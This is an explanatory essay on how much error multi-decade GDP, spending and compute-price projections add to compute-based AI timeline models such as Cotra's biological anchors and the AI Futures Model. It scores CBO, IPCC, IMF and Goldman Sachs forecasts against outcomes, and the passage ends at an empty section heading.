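# How reliable are multi-decade economic projections as inputs to AI timeline models?

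## What AI timeline models take from economics

An AI timeline model estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, either as a single date or as a probability for each date. That level is usually transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra built the most influential of these models in 2020 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she defined transformative AI numerically, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster.

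Most of the models rely on the finding that AI systems trained with more arithmetic have been more capable, in a fairly predictable way. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a large network until its output fits the training data. Forecasters count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They then estimate when a given AI will arrive by estimating when somebody will be able to pay for enough arithmetic. This depends in good part on economic factors: how fast economic output grows, how cheap computing becomes, how much firms will spend on hardware, and what chips, electricity and data centres a country can supply. Some models extend their assumptions about these factors as far as 2100. People have been projecting the same quantities for decades, and their record gives some idea of how much error such assumptions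 add to an estimated arrival date.

### The core equation

Stripped down, a compute-based timeline model is one multiplication:

effective compute in year *t* = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

Spending is the inflation-adjusted amount a developer pays for the computation in a single training run. FLOP per dollar, or price-performance, is how much computation a dollar buys. The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods have cut the computation needed for a fixed level of performance since some base year. With a gain of 10, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP performs as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP run using base-year methods. The definition in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has only two factors, the efficiency gain and the training compute. Splitting training compute into spending and FLOP per dollar brings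 economic quantities into the model.

Arrival comes in the first year in which effective compute reaches the training requirement, the number of FLOP that base-year methods would need to produce the target system. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. While those rates hold steady, the wait is

years to arrival = log(requirement ÷ effective compute today) ÷ sum of the three log growth rates

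In base-ten logarithms, the numerator of that fraction is a distance in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the denominator is a speed in orders of magnitude per year. GDP, which appears in neither formula, enters through a further assumption that nobody will spend more than some share of a national economy on one training run. Under this assumption, spending can grow faster than the economy for a while, but its growth must eventually slow to the economy's rate.

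### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to "train" one. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that this question has no single answer, so Cotra used six estimates, called anchors. The lowest, based on the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32, suggests a requirement of about 10²⁸ FLOP. The highest, based on the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons, suggests about 10⁴¹. Of the four in between, one is based on the size of the human genome and three on neural networks with the brain's processing power. Those three differ in how much experience a system is assumed to need before it can tell whether a change to it has helped, and together they carry 65% of the weight. Cotra reserved another 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

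The other half of the model estimates how much compute a developer can afford. Its inputs fit in a short table, and their values are the settings in Cotra's public spreadsheet. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* is the best guide to the reasons for most of these values, and it collects Cotra's arguments from the report and its 2022 update.

| Input | Value | Cotra's grounds |
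|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4×10¹⁷ | Rental price of an Nvidia V100 chip running at a third of its peak speed |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years, levelling off after about six orders of magnitude | A slow recent trend, a faster older one, and expected gains from specialised chips |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | OpenAI's 2018 estimate of how fast training runs were growing, and the resources of firms like Google |
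| Doubling time of spending from 2025 | 2 years | A guess at what a company could pay in 2040 |
| Ceiling on spending | 1% of frontier GDP (the output of the largest national economy) | The Manhattan and Apollo projects |
| Growth of frontier GDP to 2100 | 3% a year | Average US growth over the past few decades |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 years | Falling training costs of image classifiers, slowed by judgement |

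The spreadsheet simplifies some figures. Hadshar gives Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years over the whole period and 2 years only until 2040. Hadshar also gives a range of 2 to 3.5 years for the requirement to halve, depending on the anchor.

Some of the figures have less support than they appear to. The two-year doubling time for spending comes from a series of rough guesses, which are reasonable but not measured. The relevant companies held $50–100 billion in cash and had market values around ten times that. They could perhaps borrow up to half their market value, and AI would enlarge their share of the economy. A final training run might take between a tenth and a half of a project's budget. From this, Cotra estimated about $100 billion for one run in 2040. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years requires spending to double every 2.3 years.

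In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, Cotra acknowledged that the numbers were in flux and that many inputs were not pinned down well. She wrote that the hardware prices were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* cites her remark that she spent most of her time on the training requirement and relatively little on hardware prices, algorithms and spending, the inputs that draw on economics.

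It helps to run the equation once by hand. In 2025, $1 billion at 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4×10²⁶ FLOP. Each year spending grows 1.41-fold, FLOP per dollar 1.32-fold and the algorithmic gain 1.41-fold, so effective compute grows 2.64-fold and gains an order of magnitude every 2.4 years. Take a requirement of 3×10³⁴ FLOP, the centre of the middle neural-network anchor. The distance is 7.9 orders of magnitude and the date comes out near the end of 2043. Now add the ceiling. One per cent of a US economy of roughly $24 trillion is $240 billion, rising 3% a year, and spending would hit it around 2042. The delay for this anchor is less than a year. For an anchor of 10³⁷ FLOP the ceiling has longer to bite, and arrival slips from about 2050 to about 2053. (Cotra's own curves flatten gradually instead of hitting a wall, so these dates are only illustrations.)

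Cotra's full model averages over all the anchors and assumes slower algorithmic progress for some of them. Epoch AI reports the resulting probability of transformative AI as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052 that Cotra rounded to 2050. In 2022 she raised the starting figure for FLOP per dollar almost tenfold, to 3.8×10¹⁸, because a newer chip was two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. In the same update, she moved her median to 2040.

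### How later models enter the same quantities

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's method for estimating the training requirement and added AI that speeds up AI research. *GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model, also includes the effect of economic growth on investment in AI. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* bounds the training requirement using neural scaling laws, the measured relations between training compute and performance, without using the brain as a reference. Investment is still one of its four adjustable components.

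The AI Futures Model departed more sharply from this pattern. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released it in December 2025. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the model still measures progress in effective compute but uses a benchmark to set the endpoint. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. The modellers extrapolate this "time horizon" to the length they think would mark an Automated Coder, an AI able to replace a developer's entire coding staff, and then find the corresponding level of effective compute.

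Compute enters as a time series, calculated beforehand, of the amount available to the leading developer each year. The modellers expect growth to slow as developers run up against limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a simplified version by Thomas Kwa, approximates the later part of the series with annual growth that falls from 100% in 2030 to 25% in 2058. That curve includes an implicit economic forecast of how long investors will keep paying, but the model has no GDP figure that a sceptic could change.

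| Model | How compute grows | Role of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Spending and FLOP per dollar, each on its own trend | Caps spending |
| Davidson, 2023 | Spending and FLOP per dollar, with AI speeding up hardware research | Output rises as AI automates work |
| GATE, 2025 | Investment that responds to growth | Both an input and a result |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Preset series for the leading developer | None |
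| METR, February 2026 | Preset: 2.6-fold a year to 2029, then slowing | None |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | The December 2025 series, unrevised | None, though company revenue helps set the finishing line |

A model that extrapolates capability depends less on GDP because its forecast covers a shorter period. An economy growing 3% a year grows 16% in five years, while compute on a path like METR's grows about a hundredfold. An error in the GDP figure is negligible compared with that growth in compute.

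Errors in GDP projections make little difference even when a forecast uses GDP as its endpoint. The December 2025 post includes a rough check that extends the revenue of frontier AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, until it reaches $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy. This happens around the end of 2031. If the world economy were 22% larger than expected, revenue would take less than two extra months to match it.

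In practice, these forecasts change in response to evidence about AI capability. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added two more ways of estimating when that milestone will arrive, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers, though one of its forecasters noted that nobody had updated the input series since December. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would arrive some time in 2027. Its largest single piece of evidence was a METR report implying that AI already makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast. The simple methods in that update extend trends in research judgement, labour productivity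 and the share of research tasks that AI performs, and don't use any economist's projections.

AI timeline models still rely partly on economic assumptions. The AI Futures modellers' December model puts superhuman coding five years later than its predecessor did, and they attribute about one of those years to slower assumed growth in compute and in the developer's workforce. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a formal link between time horizons and research compute from the fact that both have grown at constant rates, so in its model a slowdown in compute slows the capability trend as well. METR expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall", and the first example it lists is compute and labour growth slowing around 2030. Its simulations use ranges for most of the other parameters but a single fixed path for compute.

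Economic limits may also constrain AI developers more in later years. The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips because they have taken a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the largest of them together probably still use less than half of the total. Once they hold most of it, their compute can grow only about as fast as total production, and capital expenditure on AI is already approaching $1 trillion. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* starts from production, deriving growth of 2.25-fold a year to December 2027 from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. These limits hardly matter for arrival dates in the next two or three years, but the part of a probability distribution that runs into the 2040s and beyond still requires estimates of how large the economy will be and how much of it will go into computing.

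### How to score a projection

A projection is a path calculated from stated assumptions, which may or may not be the outcome the projector thinks most likely. A forecast is a statement about what will happen. If a budget office projects output on the assumption that the law stays the same, and the law then changes, the office has in one sense not made an error. But a modeller who copies that path into a timeline model is using it as a forecast, so the full gap between projected and actual output counts as error, even if the office stated its assumptions. It is therefore useful to score a projection both on its accuracy given its assumptions and on its accuracy against what happened, because the first score helps assess the projector's method and the second helps assess how AI forecasters use the projection.

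AI forecasts show how easily conditional projections can be confused with unconditional predictions. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* states that its dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, although some of the forecasters were assuming none. Under the clarified definition, a delay caused by a government-ordered pause would no longer count as a missed forecast. Hadshar describes a starker example from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Feeding the median answers of its superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) into Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2070. When asked directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year of growth above 15%, the same group said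 3.75%. The 35% figure is what their inputs imply if Cotra's framework is right, which they probably did not believe.

The size of a miss depends on whether one measures growth or levels. The growth-rate error is the gap in percentage points a year. The level error is the ratio of projected to actual size that the gap builds up to, and after *n* years it equals

((1 + projected growth) ÷ (1 + actual growth))ⁿ

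An error of one percentage point in projected annual growth compounds to about 22% over 20 years. That would matter a great deal to a pension fund, but it would move the spending ceiling in Cotra's model by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude. Errors matter more for quantities that change quickly. Cotra had the price of computation halving every 2.5 years, while the superforecasters' answers implied 4.1 years, and after 20 years those two paths differ by a factor of almost nine. Growth-rate errors are easier to compare across projections of different lengths, but the core equation uses levels. Level errors can also make a projection look more accurate than it was, because growth that was projected too high in the first decade and too low in the second partly cancels out.

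Errors in economic projections can include both bias and scatter. Bias is the average error with its sign kept, and scatter is the spread around that average. If a forecaster has run half a point too high for thirty years, a user can subtract half a point, but scatter can't be corrected this way and calls for a wider range. The difference grows when a model multiplies several terms. Suppose that spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic gain are each wrong by a factor of 1.5. The typical error in effective compute is a factor of about 2 if the errors are independent, but 3.4 if all three are in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an example of the second case, finding that Cotra's and Davidson's errors on effective compute "unfortunately all shared the same direction".

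Economists compare output between countries by converting it to a common currency, using either market exchange rates or purchasing-power parity (PPP). PPP adjusts for the prices of similar goods in each country, which makes poorer economies look larger. The United States has the largest economy at market rates, but China has had the largest by PPP since the mid-2010s, so "frontier GDP" can refer to either country. Market rates are better for measuring a country's ability to buy chips, which are sold across borders in dollars, while PPP better reflects what it can do with its own builders, engineers and power stations. A projection made in one measure and checked against the other will appear wrong even if it was accurate. A swing in the exchange rate can also create an apparent error within a year.

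Actual GDP figures also change, because statistical agencies revise them for years afterward. Agencies occasionally change the base year or what they count as investment, which can raise the level of output for every past year at once. These changes usually affect growth rates less than levels. Measures of AI progress have a similar problem. When the AI Futures Project graded its *AI 2027* scenario in August 2026, its measure of how much AI speeds up software research was well behind schedule, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point.

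The choice of which projections to score is the hardest thing to correct for, because people remember the ones that came true. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits forecasts based on the brain's computing power with "a surprisingly good track record". It names Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, the last two of whom predicted in about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. That assessment may well be right, but these are three people whose forecasts stayed famous, and the comparison is with what their contemporaries "probably would have said". Moravec also gave two dates, 2010 in a 1988 forecast and 2040 in a 1999 one, so people can cite whichever turns out closer. Evaluators can guard against this bias by fixing the sample before looking at the outcomes, for example by scoring every edition of a regular publication, including those whose forecasts were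 badly wrong.

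## Projections of US and world output since 2000

Most of the very long output projections from the 2000s extend to 2050 or 2100, so ten-year projections offer a better record to check. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress, has made them since 1992, and its inaccurate projections are as easy to find as its accurate ones. For the world economy, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, provides a useful record. Its scenarios include a path for GDP because emissions depend on how much the world produces.

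### How CBO builds a projection

CBO starts from potential output, the most that the economy can produce with its workers, capital and technology without driving up inflation. Nobody can observe potential output directly. CBO's economists estimate its growth by adding up three parts:

growth of potential output = productivity growth + 0.7 × growth of hours worked + 0.3 × growth of capital

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the growth left over after counting extra hours and capital. The weights are approximate and follow from the contributions listed in CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2001), which shows the calculations behind the January 2001 projection. The first three steps below cover nonfarm businesses, about three-quarters of the economy.

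1. CBO's economists projected the working-age population and assumed that the share of people in the labour force would level off. Potential hours came out growing 1.1% a year to 2011, which adds 0.8 points to output growth.
2. They put the growth of capital at 5.2% a year, which adds 1.6 points. A dollar of computers counts for more than a dollar of buildings, because a machine that lasts only a few years has to earn back its cost quickly.
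3. They carried forward the productivity growth of 1996–2000, 1.5% a year. The three parts together give about 3.8%.
4. The rest of the economy grows more slowly, so potential GDP as a whole came out at 3.3% a year.
5. They judged that the economy was already producing more than it could sustain. Actual GDP therefore had to grow more slowly than potential until the two met, and they projected 3.0% a year.

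The business cycle barely appears in this procedure. Anderson (2001) told the Senate that month, in *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, that CBO does not try to forecast the pattern of booms and recessions more than two years ahead. The average growth rate is supposed to allow for both. CBO later found that US output had averaged about half a per cent below potential from 1961 to 2009, and it now sets the later years of each projection that far below potential. This slightly lowers the level of output but does not change its growth rate, so it makes no allowance for a recession that permanently lowers the path of output.

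CBO also considered methods that extrapolate from past GDP, but CBO (2001) preferred growth accounting to all of them, despite its drawbacks. CBO's projections did not seem overly optimistic at the time. In November 2000, when CBO projected that potential GDP would grow about 3.1% a year over the coming decade, St. Louis Fed (2000) warned that some readers might find the projections too pessimistic.

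### Seven projections against the outcome

The table scores the five January editions from 1997 to 2001 and two later ones. Actual growth comes from the US national accounts. A plus sign means CBO projected too much growth.

| Edition | Years covered | Projected growth, % a year | Actual growth, % a year | Growth-rate error, points | Level error in final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1997–2006 | 2.1 | 3.3 | −1.2 | −11% |
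| 1998 | 1998–2007 | 2.2 | 3.1 | −0.9 | −8% |
| 1999 | 1999–2008 | 2.3 | 2.6 | −0.3 | −3% |
| 2000 | 2000–2009 | 2.8 | 1.9 | +0.9 | +9% |
| 2001 | 2001–2010 | 3.0 | 1.8 | +1.2 | +13% |
| 2008 | 2008–2018 | 2.7 | 1.7 | +1.0 | +11% |
| 2014 | 2014–2023 | 2.6 | 2.5 | +0.1 | +1% |

CBO raised its projection every year from 1997 to 2001, and each time growth over the following decade turned out lower than in the decade before. Part of the rise came from a 1999 change in the definition of GDP to include software, which CBO estimates accounts for about 0.3 percentage points of the increase between the 1999 and 2000 editions. Adjusted for this change, the 1997 projection was closer to 0.9 percentage points too low, and the 1999 projection was about right.

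The 2008 figures come from CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2008), which was published a month after a recession began. CBO expected the economy to grow 1.7% that year and 2.8% in 2009. It grew 0.1% and then shrank 2.6%. For 2014 to 2018, CBO projected growth of 2.5% a year, almost exactly the actual rate, so the whole 11% gap between projected and actual output had opened by 2013. Extending CBO's 2.5% rate to 2024 would have given the right growth rate for a decade, but projected output would still have been 11% too high.

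Extending the January 2001 projection in the same way gives a worse result. At 3.0% a year from 2000, the US economy would have been 23% larger in 2024 than it was. In Cotra's model, frontier GDP also grows at 3% a year until 2100. CBO's own projections are now much lower. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025) projects growth of about 1.8% a year to 2035. The revised projection of September 2025, which American Action Forum's *How CBO's Latest Economic Projections Compare to Other Forecasts* (2025) summarises, also settles at about 1.8%.

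The 2014 edition was fairly accurate even though its decade included the pandemic. CBO had already lowered its projection several times, including by 0.3 points in the previous twelve months, according to its *Economic Growth Is Projected to Be Solid in the Near Term* (2014). Without that last cut, the error would have been about 0.4 points.

CBO's reviews of its own forecasts cover only shorter horizons. CBO (2015) found that its five-year forecasts of output growth since the early 1980s had a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, of 1.2 percentage points a year. The errors were about the same size in CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023), which used them to estimate a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6% and 3.1% over the next five years, around a central estimate of 1.9%. The latest review, CBO (2025), includes forecasts from as early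 as 1976 for some variables but still evaluates only the first two and first five years of each projection. Users have to score the ten-year growth forecasts themselves, as in the table above.

### Workers, capital, productivity and the crisis

The 2001 projection could have failed in any of its three parts. The clearest breakdown by component is for a slightly later projection, from 2005. *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP* (2015), from the Washington think tank CEPR, compares that projection with CBO's 2015 estimate for the same years. In 2005 CBO projected that potential output would grow 58% between 2000 and 2015, and by 2015 it had cut this to 38.5%. For businesses outside farming, it cut annual growth in potential output from 3.43% to 2.45%. Slower growth in hours accounts for 0.43 points of that gap of about one point, slower growth in capital for 0.37 and slower productivity growth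 for 0.17.

*Long-Term Economic Growth and Budget Projections* (Cashell, 2006), a review for Congress, described labour-force growth as fairly straightforward to estimate from the population's age structure, and productivity as harder. CBO's errors were nearly the reverse of what forecasters expected. Its projection for productivity growth, 1.50% a year, was close to its later estimate of 1.33%, but its projection for growth in hours, 1.0%, was more than twice the later figure of 0.42%. Demographers can count the people who will be of working age in ten years, because all of them have been born, but they can't count how many will want jobs or find them. CBO expected the share in the labour force to hold steady, and it fell.

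CEPR compares two CBO estimates of potential GDP with each other, not with actual GDP, so the comparison shows how CBO's judgement changed. Some of that change may be a reaction to a long slump. Actual GDP grew only 33% between 2000 and 2015, less than even the reduced estimate of potential.

The same problem affects attempts to isolate the 2008 crisis. Between January 2007 and February 2014, CBO cut its projection of potential output in 2017 by about 7%, a revision listed in its *Long-Term Economic Analysis*. CBO's director attributed about 5.25 percentage points of the cut to a reassessment of trends that predated the crisis, and the rest to the recession's after-effects, according to ForexLive's *CBO slashes US output projections* (2014). *Potential output revised downwards* (2014) attributes about 65% of the cut to earlier trends, and about 40% of the whole cut to falling labour force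 participation. After a further downgrade brought the total to about 9%, Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report* attributed only half of it to older trends. By CBO's own estimates, then, at least half of the lost potential output had little to do with the crisis.

The timing of the shortfall in actual GDP suggests a larger role for the crisis. In 2007 output was about 4% below CBO's January 2001 projection. By 2010 the gap was 13%, so most of it opened in those three years. Both findings can be true if the housing boom kept output high for a few years while the underlying trend was already slowing. CEPR puts more of the blame on the failure to restore full employment after 2008, which discouraged firms from investing. This can't be settled from the figures, because nobody knows how many of the people who stopped working after 2008 would have stopped anyway.

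A rougher test is to drop 2008 and 2009 from both the projection and the outcome. The error in the 2001 projection then falls from 1.2 percentage points a year to 0.5, and the error in the 2008 projection falls from 1.0 to 0.4. About two-fifths of each error remains, even though this test favors the forecasters by excluding the slump and keeping the recovery from it.

### World output

The IPCC published its main set of long-run scenarios in 2000. It said they were not predictions and gave them no probabilities. In these scenarios, world output grows by between about 2.3% and 3.4% a year from 1990 to 2020. Actual growth at market exchange rates was about 2.7% a year. World output in 2020 was therefore more than a tenth too low in the slowest scenario and about a fifth too high in the fastest. Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against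 historical global emissions*, compared growth rates between 1990 and 2017 and also found that actual growth was within the scenarios' range.

This is a respectable result, but the test was easy. The comparison starts in 1990, so a third of the period was over before the scenarios appeared, and the range was wide enough that the outcome was likely to fall within it. There are also signs that the range was rather high. In the slow-growth family of the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, income per person rises 1.3% a year over the century, slightly faster than the actual world rate of 1.2% from 1970 to 1995. At the other end were scenarios in which poor countries quickly catch up with rich ones. The IPCC records that these remained in dispute within the writing team because of the productivity growth they required. Scenarios that other researchers published over the next few years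 had a median GDP about 7% lower than those in the older literature, according to the IPCC's *GDP growth rates in the new literature*.

The IPCC's later scenarios did worse. In *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) examined two later sets of scenarios, most of which start in 2005. The older set supported the IPCC's 2014 assessment, and the newer set, called the shared socioeconomic pathways, supported the next one. For each region, they subtracted actual growth in 2005–2017 from the growth that each scenario projected for 2005–2020. They measured actual GDP in the same units as each set, using market exchange rates for the older set and purchasing-power parity for the newer. Projected growth in output per person was too high in every region in all of the newer baseline scenarios, and in every region except Asia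 in most of the older ones. The population projections were about right, so almost all of the error in GDP came from output per person.

When Burgess and colleagues also excluded 2008 and 2009, the error almost vanished in the rich countries of the OECD and shrank a good deal in the former Soviet Union, but hardly changed in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. They point to the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation in these last regions, where growth had fallen short of projections by roughly one to three percentage points a year. Over twelve years, errors of that size make the projected size of a regional economy 13% to 43% too high. For output per person to catch up with the scenarios by 2040, these regions would have to grow at or above the top of the range economists expect.

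Twelve years is a short period in which to judge scenarios that run to 2100, and this one included a global recession. The newer scenarios are also less independent than they look, because their growth rates up to 2018 rest largely on projections by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Their early errors are therefore partly the IMF's. Pedersen and colleagues similarly found that world GDP growth since 2005 was below the range of the newer scenarios.

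### Are long-run forecasts too optimistic?

The scenarios could have turned out too high because of a decade of bad luck. Studies of many forecasts better show whether forecasters tend to be too optimistic, though the available studies also have limits.

*The Growth Forecast Puzzle*, by Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, is the widest study comparing long-range growth forecasts with outcomes. It uses forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that averages the forecasts of many institutions. The forecasts were made between 1998 and 2018 for 38 economies that produce about 90% of world output. Forecasts of average growth six to ten years ahead were on average 1.2 percentage points a year too high, compared with 0.7 points for forecasts three years ahead. Forecasts of world growth made a decade earlier exceeded the outcome in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. An error of 1.2 points a year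 makes the projected level of output about 12% too high after ten years, which is close to CBO's misses of 2001 and 2008. Both results depend heavily on the same bad decade, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kose and colleagues acknowledge that their outcomes come mainly from the crisis and the years after it.

Economists at the IMF examined longer forecasts: 308 growth paths, each covering 20 years, that IMF and World Bank staff drew up between 2006 and 2013 to judge whether 70 low-income countries could carry their debts. It was too early to compare these with outcomes, so the economists built a statistical benchmark from countries' growth since 1950. Because unusual growth tends to fade, the benchmark predicts annual growth in income per person over the next decade as 1.26% plus 0.31 times the previous decade's rate. For a country that had been growing 2.4% a year, the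 sample average, it gives 2.0%. The staff typically forecast 3.1%. The excess was larger at 20 years, and forecasts by the OECD and Consensus Economics for richer countries showed a similar excess at ten.

The 1.1-point gap is measured against a benchmark rather than actual outcomes, which makes it weaker evidence of bias. The IMF economists could check outcomes only for forecasts up to five years ahead. They did so for 188 countries, excluding forecasts made in 2008 or later, and found much less optimism. It rose from 0.06 points for the current year to about 0.3 points for two years ahead, then stayed close to that level up to five years ahead. The samples differ, but the contrast suggests that 1.1 points overstates the bias in calmer times.

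Forecasts of Japan's growth were too high even with the financial crisis excluded. In 2006 and 2007, 608 economists, most of them academics, answered an economics ministry survey asking for the country's average growth over the next ten years, assuming no major shocks. Morikawa, in *How often do economic forecasters get it right?*, compared their answers with actual growth, leaving out fiscal years 2008 and 2009 because the question had ruled out such shocks. The answers were still 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points a year too high for real growth. The comparison included the 2011 earthquake, which was arguably also a major shock, so the overestimate may be a little smaller without it.

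### Why forecasters overshoot

One explanation is that forecasters extend recent growth. CBO's projections from 1997 to 2001 fit this explanation well. As the boom continued, CBO assumed that more of it would carry over into the next ten years. The January 2001 projection assumed that productivity would keep growing at its late-1990s rate and that capital would grow slightly faster than it had during the investment boom. Kose and colleagues also find that long-term forecasts rise after a period of strong growth. The average forecast for world growth rose from 3.0% in 1998 to 3.4% in 2007, just before the crisis.

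The IMF figures suggest that extrapolation is the smaller part of the story in poor countries. For a country with no growth in the past decade, the typical staff forecast was 0.9 points above the benchmark. For one that had grown 6% a year it was 1.3 points above. If extrapolation were the main cause, forecasts for stagnant economies should have been close to the benchmark or below it. Instead, forecasters expected good times to last and bad times to end. (The IMF economists themselves are wary of dividing the bias too precisely on the basis of these lines.)

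Political optimism may add a few tenths of a point to official growth projections in some countries, but it can't account for the US error, because private forecasters were also too optimistic. Governments do have a motive, since projecting fast growth lets them promise more and borrow less on paper. The Japanese government's 2006 strategy assumed 2.2% growth a year, 0.9 points above the actual rate of 1.3% without the crisis years, while the economists' projections were 0.5 to 0.6 points too high. In the IMF data, optimism was greater for countries about to enter an IMF lending programme. But in Morikawa's survey, forecasters at private institutes were 0.2 to 0.3 points more optimistic than academics. For the US decade beginning in 2001, CBO projected 3.0% growth a year, the Clinton administration 3.1%, and the Blue Chip survey of about 50 private forecasters 3.3%.

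Crises explain more of the error. Forecasters usually assume that nothing will go badly wrong, and deep recessions are larger than the booms that might offset them. If an economy grows 2.5% in normal years but permanently loses 8% of its output once every twenty years, its average growth is about 2.1%. A forecaster who predicts the normal rate correctly will still be 0.4 points too high over the long run. Removing 2008 and 2009 cut CBO's errors by more than half and nearly eliminated those that Burgess and colleagues found in rich countries. It made little difference in most poorer regions, where wars and political collapses did similar damage in other years. A modeller who excludes crisis years as exceptional is assuming that nothing comparable will happen in the next thirty years.

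### When the errors ran the other way

Forecasters underestimated US growth in the late 1990s, so projections are not always too optimistic. Labour productivity growth in US business rose from about 1.5% a year between 1974 and 1995 to 2.9% after 1995, helped by heavy investment in computers, and nobody's projections had allowed for this. Economic growth averaged 4.1% over 1996–2000, whereas in 1995 CBO had forecast 2.2%, the Blue Chip forecasters 2.4% and the administration 2.5%.

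Cashell evaluated all three forecasters on predictions made since the mid-1980s, at horizons of up to five years and with outcomes to 2005. CBO's forecasts were on average 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points too low, and Blue Chip's were also too low. The administration's forecasts were the closest to right on average because they were more optimistic in a period when growth exceeded the other two forecasts. None of the three showed a statistically significant bias, and the typical error was a little over one percentage point at both one-year and five-year horizons.

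The seven CBO projections in the table show much the same pattern over ten years. Their errors average +0.1 points, but the typical error (the root mean square) is 0.9 points, which puts the level of output off by about 9% by the end of the decade. The first five projections are for overlapping decades that all include 2001 to 2006, so the seven in effect cover two or three separate episodes, one a surprise acceleration and the others a slowdown and a crisis. That is too few to establish a fixed bias for the United States. The evidence that forecasts are too optimistic is stronger across many countries, where the average error was well above zero, but most of those forecasts also covered the same global recession.

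Correcting for past bias could even have increased the error. CBO's forecasts had been too low for years before January 2001, so adjusting that month's projection for those misses would have raised it and made one of the worst projections in the table worse.

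## Projections of national economies and national capacity

CBO projects a single economy in its own currency. Ranking countries decades ahead also requires assumptions about how fast poorer countries will catch up and what their currencies will be worth. The best-known attempt is Goldman Sachs's *Dreaming With BRICs* (Wilson and Purushothaman, 2003). It projected the economies of Brazil, Russia, India and China to 2050 and compared them with those of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Italy, which it called the G6. Goldman's economists have redone the projections several times since, so we can examine how their views changed as well as where they were wrong.

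### How the BRICs model works

The model splits growth in much the same way as CBO does:

growth of GDP = productivity growth + ⅔ × growth of the workforce + ⅓ × growth of capital

1. The workforce follows US Census Bureau projections of the population aged 15 to 60.
2. Investment adds to capital each year, and 4% of the existing stock wears out. Investment takes 19% of GDP in Brazil, 22% in India, 25% in Russia and 36% in China, where it later falls to 30%.
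3. Productivity grows 1.3% a year, the assumed US rate, plus a catch-up bonus of 1.5% times the natural logarithm of US income per person divided by the country's own. A country with a tenth of US income gets 4.8% a year in total, and one with half of it gets 2.3%. Brazil and India start with a smaller bonus because of weaker schooling and infrastructure.
4. The currency rises against the dollar, after inflation, by however much output per worker grows faster than 2% a year.

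The third step makes growth fade as a country gets richer. Wilson and Purushothaman included this step because simple extrapolation "gives silly answers". If China had kept growing at 8% a year, its economy would be 25 times the size of the US economy by 2050.

The fourth step relies on the well-known tendency of prices in poor countries to rise towards those of rich countries as productivity improves, which moves the exchange rate towards purchasing-power parity. Productivity growth therefore raises dollar GDP twice, through real output and through the exchange rate. If projected productivity growth is one percentage point too high for 20 years, real output comes out 22% too high and dollar output almost 50% too high. When Wilson and Purushothaman cut China's catch-up rate by a third in a sensitivity test, its projected average growth to 2050 fell from 4.8% to 4.3%. That slower growth alone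 would make the economy about a fifth smaller in 2050, but projected dollar GDP for that year fell by 39%.

Wilson and Purushothaman also ran the method from 1960 for eleven countries, using actual population figures. It did well for rich countries, but its projections were too high for Brazil, Argentina and India and too low, sometimes by a lot, for the fast-growing Asian economies. They found these results "generally encouraging". The errors in their later projections followed much the same pattern, except for India.

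### Growth, country by country

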